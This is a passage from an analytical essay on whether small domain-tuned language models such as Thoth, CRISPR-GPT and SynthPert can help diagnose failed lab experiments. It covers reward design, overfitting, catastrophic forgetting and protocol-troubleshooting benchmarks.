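Feigenbaum came to accept part of this criticism. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) restated the knowledge principle and added a "Breadth Hypothesis". This hypothesis holds that in unexpected situations a program must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge, or draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

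MYCIN had no general knowledge to fall back on when its rules did not cover a case. A small specialist today usually starts as a general model, so it probably has some information about how fast cholera kills. People who favour small specialists can therefore argue, as they could not in 1987, that domain data is enough when added to modest general training. This is easier to defend than the claim that domain data is enough alone.

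Research on human troubleshooters gives this view some support. In 1985 Nancy Morris and William Rouse reviewed experiments on how people find faults in equipment and concluded that teaching the theory behind a system helped little by itself. Guiding people in using what they knew about the system, or giving them a procedure, helped more. The Dutch study of frigate engineers conflicts with this only on which knowledge of the equipment matters, and neither side recommends that technicians study other fields. If the review's conclusion carries over to language models, training on a few thousand diagnosed failures could help more than training on additional textbooks.

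*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models in 28 disciplines, reports that smaller specialised models often outperform much larger general ones. One reason it gives is that general models use much of their capacity for web text, many languages and casual conversation. This is a weak argument for most small specialists, because their general training used their capacity in the same way. A better reason is that developers in a single field can check a model's training answers against a reliable source, such as a mathematical solver or a chemical database. Troubleshooting has no such solver, and the survey notes that wet-lab disciplines have few ready resources for building specialist models.

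### A small model trained on protocols

Thoth is an 8-billion-parameter model specialised in writing laboratory protocols. Sun, Jiang and colleagues built it from Qwen3-8B, a general model, using about 12,000 published protocols from 27 areas of biology (*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism*, 2025). GPT-5 Chat, a much larger model, turned the protocols into eight kinds of questions and answers, including troubleshooting. Training consisted of continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, all on eight data-centre graphics cards.

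The reinforcement learning needed a reward that a computer could calculate without asking a person or another model. Thoth writes each step twice, first as a structured record of the action, its objects and its settings, and then as a sentence. The reward compares the records with those in a reference answer:

$$\text{reward} = I_{\text{format}} \cdot I_{\text{consistency}} \cdot r_{\text{scale}} \cdot r_{\text{semantics}}$$

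The first two terms, each either 1 or 0, check that the answer has the required format and that the sentences match the records. The third term compares the number of steps in the answer and the reference. If they differ by $d$ steps, the term equals $\cos(\pi d/2M)$, where $M$ is 60% of the reference's step count, rounded down (but at least 1). It is zero once $d$ reaches $M$. For a five-step reference, $M$ is 3, so the term is 0.87 with one extra step, 0.5 with two and 0 with three. Wordy steps reduce it further.

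The last term gives a point for correct order and partial credit for the right objects and settings. If the reference is "harvest, lyse, centrifuge, quantify", an answer that leaves out "centrifuge" keeps the order point because the remaining steps are still in sequence. The point is lost if an answer puts "centrifuge" before "lyse".

This reward is a sensible way to teach a model to write procedures, but it can give a good diagnosis a low score because it measures agreement with one written remedy, and several may work at the bench. If the reference remedy for a blank gel is a four-step temperature gradient and the model adds two steps for a positive control, $M$ is 2, so the third term is zero and the whole answer gets no reward.

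Thoth averaged 52.1 over nine measures on the researchers' own test of about 600 questions. ChatGPT-4o, the best of the larger models, averaged 48.4, and Qwen3-8B scored 34.3 before the training. A 4-billion-parameter version of Thoth scored 51.1.

About 50 of the questions concern troubleshooting. Thoth averaged 46.9 on them, and the best larger model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro, averaged 41.0. The table compares Thoth with DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters that did best among the larger models on objects and settings.

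| Measure on the troubleshooting questions | Qwen3-8B, untrained on protocols | Thoth, 8 billion | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of steps as the reference | 26.0 | 53.7 | 32.0 |
| Exactly the same actions in the same order | 6.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Longest shared sequence of actions | 57.1 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| Relative order of matched actions | 46.0 | 75.7 | 48.0 |
| Right objects and settings | 18.5 | 29.9 | 30.9 |
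| Shared keywords | 35.0 | 51.2 | 49.4 |
| Wording (BLEU) | 16.0 | 40.5 | 33.1 |
| Wording (ROUGE-L) | 29.2 | 44.7 | 43.6 |
| Wording (METEOR) | 29.9 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Average | 29.3 | 46.9 | 39.0 |

The training clearly taught Thoth some content. It raised the model's score for objects and settings by more than half, to about the level of DeepSeek-V3, which is about 80 times its size. This strongly supports the view that domain data can make up for size. But nearly nine tenths of Thoth's lead over DeepSeek-V3 comes from the four measures of step count and order.

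These questions test whether a model can write out the steps of a remedy. A similar process produced the training questions and the test, so most of the failures in both are hypothetical ones that a large model generated from a successful protocol. They are probably more often obvious mistakes, such as a skipped wash or a wrong temperature, than the strange ones that hold up a laboratory for weeks.

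### Questions from people whose experiments failed

Forum posts are better material for troubleshooting, because people usually write them when something has gone wrong. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments*, collected 11 years of discussion from a public Google group on CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. They turned about 4,000 threads into over 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, and used these to fine-tune a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The tuned model did 8% better than the original on basic gene-editing questions and about 20% better on questions from real research.

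The knowledge principle would predict the larger gain on research questions. Basic facts about CRISPR are in textbooks and review articles, which were presumably in the original model's training data. Advice about a particular cell line that keeps dying is harder to find, and a few thousand exchanges between scientists seem to have supplied some of it. This is the best evidence so far that a small amount of the right data helps.

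How the tuned model compares with a large one is less clear. The researchers made it one part of a question-answering system that also searches about 50 key papers and uses GPT-4o, a large general model. Three experts graded answers to 40 questions without knowing which system had written them, and rated the combined system 12% higher than GPT-4o alone for accuracy, 15% for reasoning and 32% for conciseness. Because the combined system includes GPT-4o, the result shows that domain sources improve a large model but gives little evidence about whether the small model could replace it.

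One of the test questions came close to real troubleshooting. A scientist had edited MCF-7 breast cancer cells, sorted them into single cells and found that they grew poorly. GPT-4o listed nine possible factors or options, at least two of which did not apply to MCF-7 cells. The combined system gave a short list of likely causes and ways to address them. By the ordering rule for repairs, its list was better because it left out causes that would have taken time to check and had almost no chance of being right. But diagnosis was only one part of the 40-question test, which also covered basic knowledge, applications, ethics and safety, so the overall score measures how well a system answers questions about gene editing in general.

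Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the full system struggled with complex requests and rare biological cases. People most need help with these cases, and forum users are least likely to have discussed them.

### Outscoring the teacher

A small model can at least match the large one it learns from, as SynthPert, a specialist with 8 billion parameters, did on one narrow task. Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Biological Reasoning in LLMs via Synthetic Reasoning Traces*, trained it to predict, given a cell type and two genes, whether disturbing the first gene raises, lowers or does not change the activity of the second.

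The teacher was o4-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers gave it the real result of each experiment and asked it to explain the mechanism. Another large model graded the explanations on a five-point scale, and only those graded "excellent" went into the training set. That left about 14,000 explanations, drawn from about 2% of the available data.

SynthPert then answered 89% of new cases correctly, against 52% for o4-mini and 15% for the small model before training. It could outperform its teacher, o4-mini, because the explanations contained information that o4-mini lacked about how the experiments had turned out. But the same small model scored only 52% when the researchers trained it on the results without explanations.

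The 89% is only slightly better than the score of a program that always answered "no change", which would be right about 85% of the time because the gene does not change in about 85% of cases. SynthPert's main improvement is in the rarer cases where a gene's activity falls. Its F1 score there (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) was 0.53, compared with 0.18 for o4-mini. On genes whose activity rises, the two were nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.20. SynthPert missed 86% of these genes, while o4-mini missed 38% but raised many more false alarms.

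SynthPert predicts outcomes and does not diagnose failures, but the two skills are related. Diagnosing a failure with Bayes' rule requires the probability of each result under each suspected cause, and estimating that probability is a prediction. A model that predicts well could therefore help choose a test that distinguishes between the causes. Someone would still have to list the causes and say how common they are.

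The method may matter more for troubleshooting than the model does. A laboratory that had confirmed the causes of a few thousand failures could ask a large model to explain how each cause led to the failure, then train a small model on the good explanations. However, a fluent explanation can be wrong. Phillips and colleagues checked 17 of SynthPert's chains of reasoning by hand and found that 92% of the statements were true when the prediction was right and 76% when it was wrong. The wrong predictions relied more on general statements about biological processes, probably because little had been published about the genes involved.

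### Failed runs as training data

The main obstacle to this plan is the lack of data on confirmed failures. Magas proposes a public dataset to address this in *Experimental Attempts in Electronic Lab Notebooks*. Notebooks often record failed runs, departures from the planned procedure and what people did next. Many laboratories now keep their notebooks electronically and some publish them, but public datasets of individual attempts are still scarce.

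Each record in the proposed dataset would describe one run. For the blank gel, it might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Amplify a gene from a new batch of samples |
| Hypothesis, if the notebook gives one | The old primers will work on this batch |
| Run text | The notebook's own account of the PCR |
| Observations | Ladder visible, control band clear, sample lanes blank |
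| Status | Failed |
| Deviation | Used a new extraction kit |
| Response | Diluted the template tenfold and ran it again |
| Evidence | The notebook passages that support any inferred label |

A lab notebook can record the whole search for a cause, including the wrong turns, where a published protocol might include only a note to dilute the template. From many such records, a model could learn how often each cause occurs, which is the prior in Bayes' rule. Almost no protocol gives this information. A troubleshooting table might list a bad template and an inactive enzyme side by side even if one is 50 times as common as the other. The model could also learn what a half-failed result looks like and which remedies people tried without success.

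The deviation field could be the most valuable, because experienced troubleshooters often ask first about recent changes. But people record only the changes they notice. The Glasgow physicists would not have written "thread too long" in their notebooks, because they did not know the length mattered. Notebooks also rarely prove the cause, because people often skip the confirming run. A model trained on such notes would learn what people did before the problem went away, which is a useful but imperfect guide. Magas's evidence field helps readers check whether the notebook supports an inferred label.

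Small models also have an advantage unrelated to how they reason, which is that a laboratory could train one on its private notebooks using its own machines. The training data would then include failures involving the laboratory's own thermal cycler and its supplier's enzyme, which no general model has been trained on. Giving a large model access to the notebooks when asking it a question could achieve something similar, but only if the laboratory allowed the text to be sent off-site.

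### When the test resembles the training data

Results like Thoth's are open to the objection that the test resembled the training too closely. Simple copying is unlikely to explain the scores, because Sun and colleagues removed near-duplicate protocols and built the test from 400 protocols that they processed separately. But the model was trained on the same types of question in the same format, and five of the nine test measures come from the same scheme as its training reward.

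The researchers also trained a version of Thoth with a reward based only on how closely its wording matched the reference. It scored slightly higher than Thoth on two of the wording measures, but matched the reference's number of steps in 44.5% of answers, compared with 53% for Thoth. Each reward mostly improved the scores that measured similar things. GPT-5 averaged 32.8, below the untuned 8-billion-parameter model that Thoth started from. It is unlikely to have known less about laboratory work, but the researchers say reasoning models write procedures that are too long.

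Sometimes the longer answer may have been better. One question was how to fix and stain small clusters of cells for microscopy. The four steps in the reference answer wash and fix the cells but never stain them. Grok 4, a large reasoning model, gave 13 steps that included the staining, and the paper describes this as overthinking.

Thoth also beat GPT-5 at recognising errors in written protocols, a skill closer to diagnosis, scoring 80.8% to GPT-5's 67.7% on an outside benchmark, BioProBench. However, Thoth's training included about 104,000 error-correction examples from the same benchmark, and the researchers warn that some test material may have leaked into the training data.

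Other results are harder to explain this way. Thoth improved on its starting model by an average of about 11% on three broader biomedical tests that don't require protocols. Experts graded CRISPR-GPT's answers without a reward formula to match. SynthPert scored 87% on a cell type that the researchers had kept out of its training. Always answering "no change" would have scored about 86%, but SynthPert's F1 score for genes whose expression fell was 0.45, against o4-mini's 0.21. So specialist training carries over to some new material. But none of these tests included a failure whose cause was of a kind missing from the model's training data. The larger models in all three comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, as would specialists built on newer small models.

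A defender of small models can also accept the objection but deny that it matters, because most laboratory failures resemble earlier ones. A group that runs PCR every day keeps seeing the same few faults, so a test full of familiar faults is a fair test of an assistant for that group.

Whether this reply works depends on what share of failures are familiar. Suppose a specialist solves 80% of familiar failures and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and a generalist solves 65% and 50%. They do equally well overall when two thirds of failures are familiar. If 90% are, the specialist solves 74% overall and the generalist 63.5%.

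But people don't ask for help with every failure. If experienced staff fix 80 of the 90 familiar failures in every 100 by themselves, they need help with the other 10 and with the 10 unfamiliar ones. The specialist solves 50% of those 20, and the generalist solves 57.5%. The same specialist could therefore be more useful than the generalist to a new student, who needs help with everything, but less useful to experienced staff.

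## What training on domain data adds and what it takes away

Fesser and colleagues measured the same kind of gap in real specialists as in the invented example, where the specialist solves 80% of familiar failures and 20% of unfamiliar ones. They tested when further training teaches a small model something general about biology and when it only fits the model to its training cases. They used prediction tasks, in which the model receives all the evidence at once and gives one answer. None of the tasks involves a failed experiment, but they still matter for troubleshooting because a model that can't apply its training to a new disease may not be able to apply it to a new kind of fault either.

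### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

In their main experiments, Fesser and colleagues trained two general models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on one task at a time. For every task, they set aside two groups of test cases. The in-domain cases resemble the training data, while the out-of-domain cases come from a pathway, disease or species absent from it.

In the DNA task, the model receives a stretch of DNA with and without a mutation, the genes involved, and a diagram of how they interact. It has to name the disease the mutation contributes to. The dataset has 1,449 examples from 298 pathways, and the out-of-domain cases come from pathways that are new to the model. Each training example includes an explanation of about 300 words written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a larger model, so the training is partly distillation.

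In the RNA task, the model receives data on five genes in healthy and diseased cells and picks the best drug target. Training covers four diseases, and the out-of-domain cases are all about a fifth, the liver cancer hepatoblastoma. In a third task, the model identifies what a protein does, and the training data leaves out two species.

The out-of-domain DNA cases may still resemble the training cases. The 298 pathways lead to only 37 diseases, so a new pathway probably often ends in a disease from the training data. The questions also name the genes. In one example, the mutation is in SOD1 and the right answer is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which textbooks link to that gene. A model could answer correctly from that association without following the pathway. Fesser and colleagues scored only the final answers and acknowledge that they can't fully separate biological reasoning from shortcuts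 like this.

### Repeating the same examples

Developers often train on the same examples several times during supervised fine-tuning. Fesser and colleagues compared models after 1 to 32 passes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows the effect of adding reinforcement learning.

| Task, model size and test cases | Untuned | 1 pass | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes | 32 passes | With reinforcement learning |
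|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 1.7 billion, in-domain | 56.2 | 72.4 | 86.6 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 92.4 |
| DNA, 1.7 billion, out-of-domain | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 81.5 |
| DNA, 4 billion, in-domain | 59.3 | 84.8 | 89.0 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 95.2 |
| DNA, 4 billion, out-of-domain | 58.2 | 70.2 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 83.8 |
| RNA, 1.7 billion, in-domain | 21.9 | 61.4 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 78.5 |
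| RNA, 1.7 billion, out-of-domain | 19.5 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 56.1 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| RNA, 4 billion, in-domain | 22.6 | 77.8 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.4 |
| RNA, 4 billion, out-of-domain | 20.2 | 54.3 | 60.6 | 62.7 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 74.5 |

On the DNA task, the smaller model's in-domain accuracy rises from 72% after one pass to 91% after 16. (The paper's text gives the starting point as about 68%; the figures here come from its table of exact results.) Out-of-domain accuracy peaks at 74% after four passes, then falls to 69%. The gap between the two scores grows from 4 points after one pass to 20 points after 16. A developer who tested only on familiar cases would choose 16 passes and expect 91% accuracy, but would get 70% on unfamiliar cases.

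Most of the benefit remains after the extra passes, however. The untuned model scored 58% on the unfamiliar DNA cases. Training raised that by 16 points at its best, and the extra passes then lowered it by 5. In all three tasks and at both model sizes, the out-of-domain score after 32 passes was still well above the untuned model's. Some of the early gain probably came from learning to use a new kind of input, since the untuned models did no better than guessing on the RNA task. Even so, fine-tuning clearly taught these models something that applies to new cases.

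Fesser and colleagues attribute the later decline to over-specialisation, in which the model fits the same explanations ever more closely. Training on new examples causes less over-specialisation than repeating old ones. On the protein task, the smaller model scored 0.12 out of domain after one pass over 4,000 examples and 0.22 after one pass over 20,000, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nearly all of this improvement came within the first 12,000 examples, after which the score levelled off but did not fall. A laboratory with a few hundred diagnosed failures would probably do better to collect more than to train on the same ones 16 times.

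The size of the decline depends on the base model and on which cases the researchers hold out. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, levelled off at 56% on the unfamiliar RNA cases instead of declining. When Fesser and colleagues held out certain cell types instead of a disease, the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell much further, from 61% after one training pass to 39% after four, though that test had only 102 cases. Their discussion mentions a fall of about 18 points on the RNA task, which is closer to the 22-point fall on cell types than to the fall of at most 6 points on hepatoblastoma.

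### What reinforcement learning and wider reading restore

Fesser and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning to their best fine-tuned models. In the DNA and RNA tasks, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and training favoured those with the correct format and conclusion. On the unfamiliar DNA cases, the smaller model rose from 72.5% to 81.5%, well above the best result from fine-tuning alone. The paper's text gives this gain as about 5 points, but its table shows 9. On the RNA task, the model gained 14 points on unfamiliar cases but lost 9 on familiar ones.

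The improvement may come from reinforcement learning rewarding any explanation that reaches the right answer, whereas fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a particular explanation. A model trained with reinforcement learning would then depend less on the wording of its training examples.

Reinforcement learning may also have raised accuracy by getting the model to give more answers that could be scored. For the smaller RNA model, Fesser and colleagues counted how many answers about the unfamiliar disease were readable, meaning they ended in a choice that could be extracted for scoring. The share was 79% after four passes of fine-tuning, 70% after eight, and 100% after one pass of reinforcement learning. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, the model after four passes was right in about 69% of its readable answers (54.7 divided by 79.1), which matches its accuracy at the end of reinforcement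 learning. In that case the model may mainly have learned to finish its answers properly, unless its unreadable answers were to the harder questions.

Reinforcement learning also works poorly alone. The smaller RNA model scored 66% on unfamiliar cases after eight passes of reinforcement learning, 57% after eight passes of fine-tuning, and 78% after one pass of fine-tuning followed by seven of reinforcement learning. A pass of reinforcement learning takes more computing than a pass of fine-tuning, so the comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning.

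Continued pre-training also helped. Before fine-tuning, Fesser and colleagues trained some models on 200,000 general biology documents from the web, which contained none of the training or test questions. This raised the smaller model's out-of-domain RNA score from 57% to 72% without reinforcement learning, and from 69% to 75% with it. They suggest that a model without this preparation has to learn the language of biology, the task and the reasoning all at once. They report a larger out-of-domain gain on the DNA task, from 72% to 94%, but the model that scored 94% scored only 84% on familiar cases. Accuracy should not be higher on unfamiliar cases, so the 94% figure is hard to rely on.

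The RNA result is evidence that domain data is valuable, but the data was a wide range of biology texts, not more worked examples of one task. For a troubleshooting model, the equivalent would be textbooks, manuals and theses from the field, followed by brief training on diagnosed failures.

### Losses outside the field

Fesser and colleagues tested their models only on biology. A specialist model can also lose abilities unrelated to its field, which is called catastrophic forgetting when severe. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured such losses in *MemSFT* after training general Qwen3 models on 500,000 examples from Biology-Instructions, a collection of 21 tasks about DNA, RNA and protein sequences. The table shows scores out of 100. The general average covers five benchmarks, three of which are also listed separately.

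| Model | Biology tasks | General average | Mathematics | Following instructions | Chinese exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, original | 5.1 | 80.6 | 95.5 | 84.5 | 79.3 |
| 8 billion, full fine-tuning | 37.3 | 67.0 | 85.2 | 47.3 | 77.0 |
| 8 billion, low-rank adapters | 32.1 | 63.5 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 77.5 |
| 14 billion, original | 6.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 | 85.7 | 83.1 |
| 14 billion, full fine-tuning | 41.2 | 51.8 | 31.2 | 18.9 | 79.7 |
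| 14 billion, low-rank adapters | 32.1 | 73.6 | 96.0 | 44.0 | 81.7 |

The models kept most of their exam knowledge but lost much of their ability to follow instructions. This would be a serious fault in a troubleshooting assistant. For example, if a researcher wrote that a fresh extraction was impossible because the original sample had run out, a model that ignored this would recommend one anyway. Under full fine-tuning, the larger model lost more of its ability to follow instructions than the smaller one. Adapters helped the larger model, which has 14 billion parameters, but the smaller one lost even more with them than with full fine-tuning.

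Wang and colleagues blame part of the loss on the long strings of DNA letters in the training data, which look nothing like ordinary language and pull a model away from the way it normally writes. To check whether ordinary text also causes a loss, they trained the 14-billion-parameter model on 55,000 legal examples. Its general average fell from 83.2 to 73.0, a third of the drop caused by the biology data, but its mathematics score still fell by 29 points. Notes about failed experiments are mostly prose, so the legal result is probably the better guide to what a troubleshooting model would lose.

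Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, found a similar pattern in chemistry. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions and answers without any reasoning in between. Full fine-tuning raised its score on the trained chemistry tasks from 19 to 60, but lowered its score on other chemistry questions from 60 to 58 and on reasoning, mathematics and coding from 42 to 34. A model specialised in physics gained almost nothing on its own task, where the original already scored 90, and its score outside that task fell from 42 to 16.

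Their explanation starts from how a reasoning model reaches an answer:

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_{\tau \to a} \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$. The right side adds up the probabilities of all the reasoning paths $\tau$ that end in that answer. Training on question-and-answer pairs raises the total without specifying which paths should become more likely, so a blind guess that happens to be right counts as much as a careful derivation. In practice, the fully tuned chemistry model produced a complete block of reasoning in only 9% of its attempts, with an average of 233 words, compared with 88% and about 2,500 words for the original.

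Pairs of symptoms and fixes are training data of this kind, so they could have the same effect on a troubleshooting model.

### Medical models and their general counterparts

Medicine has more small domain-tuned models than laboratory biology does, and medical diagnosis resembles troubleshooting, so comparisons of medical and general models are useful here. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, with UltraMedical, a version of it tuned on medical data. The general model scored slightly higher at picking the right definition of a medical term from five options (76.1% against 74.1%), but the difference could be due to chance. It was clearly better at judging whether a term in a hospital note was jargon (58.8% against 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%).

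On the jargon task, 367 of the 368 terms that only UltraMedical got wrong were ordinary terms it had called jargon. When only the general model was wrong, it had nearly always missed real jargon.

Keng and Sun looked for the reason in the models' internal components. A language model's final score for each possible answer is the sum of contributions from many components, so researchers can measure each one. Mostly the same components carried the relevant information in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to a few that favoured the answer "jargon". Adjusting the weights closed the gap. Medical training had therefore left the knowledge in place but changed how readily the model used it. UltraMedical was also overconfident, as its confident answers were wrong more often than its stated probabilities implied.

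A model tuned for troubleshooting could develop the same habit and attribute every failure to one cause. Suppose it puts the probability of a degraded sample at 98% when the true figure is 60%. A new extraction takes 16 hours, fixing the only other possible cause takes two, and a one-hour test would tell them apart. At 98%, re-extracting without the test seems faster, averaging 16.0 hours against 16.7. At the true 60%, testing first averages 11.4 hours and re-extracting without the test averages 16.8, so the model's overconfidence adds more than five hours on average.

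UltraMedical looks much better on other tests. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 medical models of under 10 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, mostly exam-style. UltraMedical averaged 57.9%, against 51.5% for Llama 3.1. Twelve of the 13 beat the general models they came from, and the exception seems to have had faulty weights.

However, an untuned general model, Qwen3-8B, had the best average, at 66.0%. The best medical model, BioMed-R1-8B, reached 61.3%. The comparison shows that a newer general model can overtake specialists built on older ones. It is not clear evidence against specialists, because none of the 13 started from Qwen3-8B and most started from older Llama models. A laboratory that tunes its own model would have to retune every time a better base model appears, or fall behind.

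Ren and colleagues also built a harder test, MR-Bench, from 1,000 real hospital admissions. The model reads a patient's record and chooses the missing medication or the right procedures from eight options. Exam scores were a poor predictor of results on this test. MedGemma-4B, which had beaten its base by 17% on the exam-style tests, scored 27% below it here. All nine Llama-based specialists improved on their bases by at least 23%, but those bases were weak. One training method, HuatuoGPT-o1, improved Llama 3.1 by 31% and the stronger Qwen2.5 by only 1.5%. Qwen2.5 apparently already had much of what the training added to Llama. Qwen3-8B scored 43.6%, slightly ahead of every specialist, and GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 64.1%.

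### How close these tasks are to diagnosis

MR-Bench is the closest of these tests to troubleshooting, because the model has to weigh messy records and choose an action. But it is still question answering, and someone has already examined the patient, written up the findings and listed the options. Much of the work in troubleshooting a failed experiment is deciding what to look at next.

Diagnosis includes some prediction, such as judging how likely a result is under each suspected cause. Fesser and colleagues' results suggest that a small model can learn to make such predictions, including for some new cases, if training stops early. The losses probably carry over to troubleshooting too, since a troubleshooter in any field has to follow instructions and calculate dilutions.

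The decline on unfamiliar cases may not carry over to laboratory troubleshooting in the same form. Fesser and colleagues argue that biology is an especially hard test of generalisation because a new disease or pathway often works by a different mechanism, whereas a new mathematics problem usually has a familiar structure. Laboratory faults are somewhere in between. A substance that is new to the model may still inhibit an enzyme in the usual way, and a good control would still expose it. But a bug in the analysis script does not resemble the faults in a PCR manual.

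None of these experiments tests whether domain training helps a model think of an unlisted cause or choose a test that distinguishes between possible causes. Citing other medical studies, Ren and colleagues report that language models often miss key evidence, ask questions that yield little, and settle on a diagnosis too early. These weaknesses are not specific to small models, and a specialist model trained only to give final answers isn't trained to overcome them.

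### Keeping the general abilities

Training on domain data does not always cause forgetting. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. They then merged each trained model with its original, setting the parameters between the old and new values. They report no catastrophic forgetting on general benchmarks. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they trained on ordinary prose, with no set answers to imitate. Merging was probably important too, because it undoes part of the change made by training.

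The benefits were modest, though, and the first ones were partly cosmetic. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with the originals' and preferred the trained ones from early in training. This preference reached 90% of its eventual gain after about 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical exam questions took about 3.5 billion. These estimates are rough, but scores for clarity and helpfulness also levelled off before scores for factual accuracy. On HealthBench, where doctors wrote the marking criteria, only two of the eight models ended above their originals and at least four ended below. A briefly trained model can therefore sound expert before it is accurate enough to justify that impression, and a new student would find the difference hard to notice.

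Tu and colleagues tried to limit the damage by restricting what training could change. In one version they updated only selected layers, and in another they used low-rank adapters.

| Model | Trained chemistry tasks | Other chemistry questions | Reasoning, mathematics and coding | Complete reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 88% |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 | 9% |
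| Low-rank adapters | 28.6 | 60.4 | 42.7 | 41% |
| Selected layers only | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 25.4 | 68.1 | 51.2 | not reported |

Training only selected layers preserved the general abilities but lost about three quarters of the gain on the trained tasks. Tu and colleagues also tried anchoring, which penalises the model during training for moving away from its original outputs. Making the penalty ten times stronger lowered the score on the trained tasks from 39 to 22 and raised the score outside chemistry from 30 to 36.

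They then distilled each specialist into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. The students closely resembled their teachers. The student of the fully tuned model scored 41 on the trained tasks but 25 outside chemistry, while the student of the model with selected layers scored 30 on the trained tasks and 42 outside chemistry. That second student beat the untuned 32-billion-parameter model on the trained tasks, but the larger model still led by about eight points on other chemistry questions.

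SynthPert learned from explanations that a larger model wrote after seeing the correct results. Tu and colleagues instead had Qwen3-8B write its own explanations of known answers, then trained it on them. Its chemistry score fell slightly, and its score outside chemistry dropped from 42 to 33. Only 16% of the explanations were complete. SynthPert probably did better because it used a stronger teacher and strict grading, so a laboratory that wants explanations of its past failures should not have the small model write them.

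The most successful remedy leaves the original model alone. Wang and colleagues put the new knowledge in a second model, which they call a memory. They first build an index of the training data that, for any piece of text, finds similar passages and the words that followed them. They train the memory to imitate this lookup. A small program called a router then decides, for each token, how much to rely on the memory:

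$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{memory}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each possible next token. The router sets $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. In a geoscience answer, $\lambda$ averaged 0.20 for grammatical words and 0.99 for the numbers in the result. With an 8-billion-parameter memory, Qwen3-8B scored 42.8 on the biology tasks, higher than with full fine-tuning, and its general average stayed at about 81.

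This method requires running two models at once, though a smaller memory reduces the computation needed. A memory with 1.7 billion parameters raised the 14-billion-parameter model's biology score from 6.6 to 30.4 without reducing its general performance. The method may suit troubleshooting less well than these tasks, where the specialised part of an answer is often a number or a label. In a diagnosis, almost every sentence mixes knowledge of the field with general reasoning, which would make routing between the models harder.

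A laboratory also has to decide when to stop training, whatever method it uses. Accuracy on familiar failures is a bad guide because it can keep rising after accuracy on unfamiliar ones starts to fall. A laboratory with 2,000 diagnosed failures could remove every case of one cause, such as inhibitors in the sample, before training. After each pass through the remaining cases, it could check whether the model still suggests an inhibitor when the evidence points to one, and keep the version that does so most often.

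## Specialists and generalists on written protocol tests

Several groups have built written tests that come closer to troubleshooting than exam questions or gene predictions do. They usually take a working protocol, plant an error in it, describe the failed result and ask for the cause. For example, a test writer could raise the annealing temperature in a PCR protocol from 58°C to 78°C, which is too hot for most primers to bind, and then describe a gel with a visible ladder but empty sample lanes.

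This method gives the writer a known answer, but it removes much of what makes laboratory failures hard to diagnose. Each test has exactly one error, and it is in the text of the protocol. At the bench, the written procedure is often fine and the fault is in the sample, a reagent or the worker's technique. A model could also find the planted error by comparing each step with values learned in training, such as the usual temperature, without using the blank lanes.

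### Where the questions come from

ProtocolQA (2024) is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. Its questions use common published protocols with glaring errors added. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) introduced a harder successor, the 125-question ProtocolQA2, in *LABBench2*. They hired biologists to plant errors in longer, more complex protocols, and asked for errors that would cause an unambiguous failure. In some questions, the model has to find the error in a full document, such as a PDF. The protocols come from two public collections and from the biologists' own files, some of which are unpublished.

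BioLP-bench (2024) covers 11 laboratory techniques, including PCR. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the task as finding the mistake that would make the experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. In a PCR protocol, a harmless change might be mixing by pipette instead of by shaking. The task is closer to proofreading than to diagnosis, but it penalises a model that flags anything unusual.

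OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not available online. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), scientists with PhDs wrote out protocols they had used themselves, and had to significantly change at least several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each of the 52 protocols, 156 in total, based on realistic mistakes such as homogenising a sample badly. Remembering the standard version of a protocol helps less on this test, and the fault is often in how someone carried out a step.

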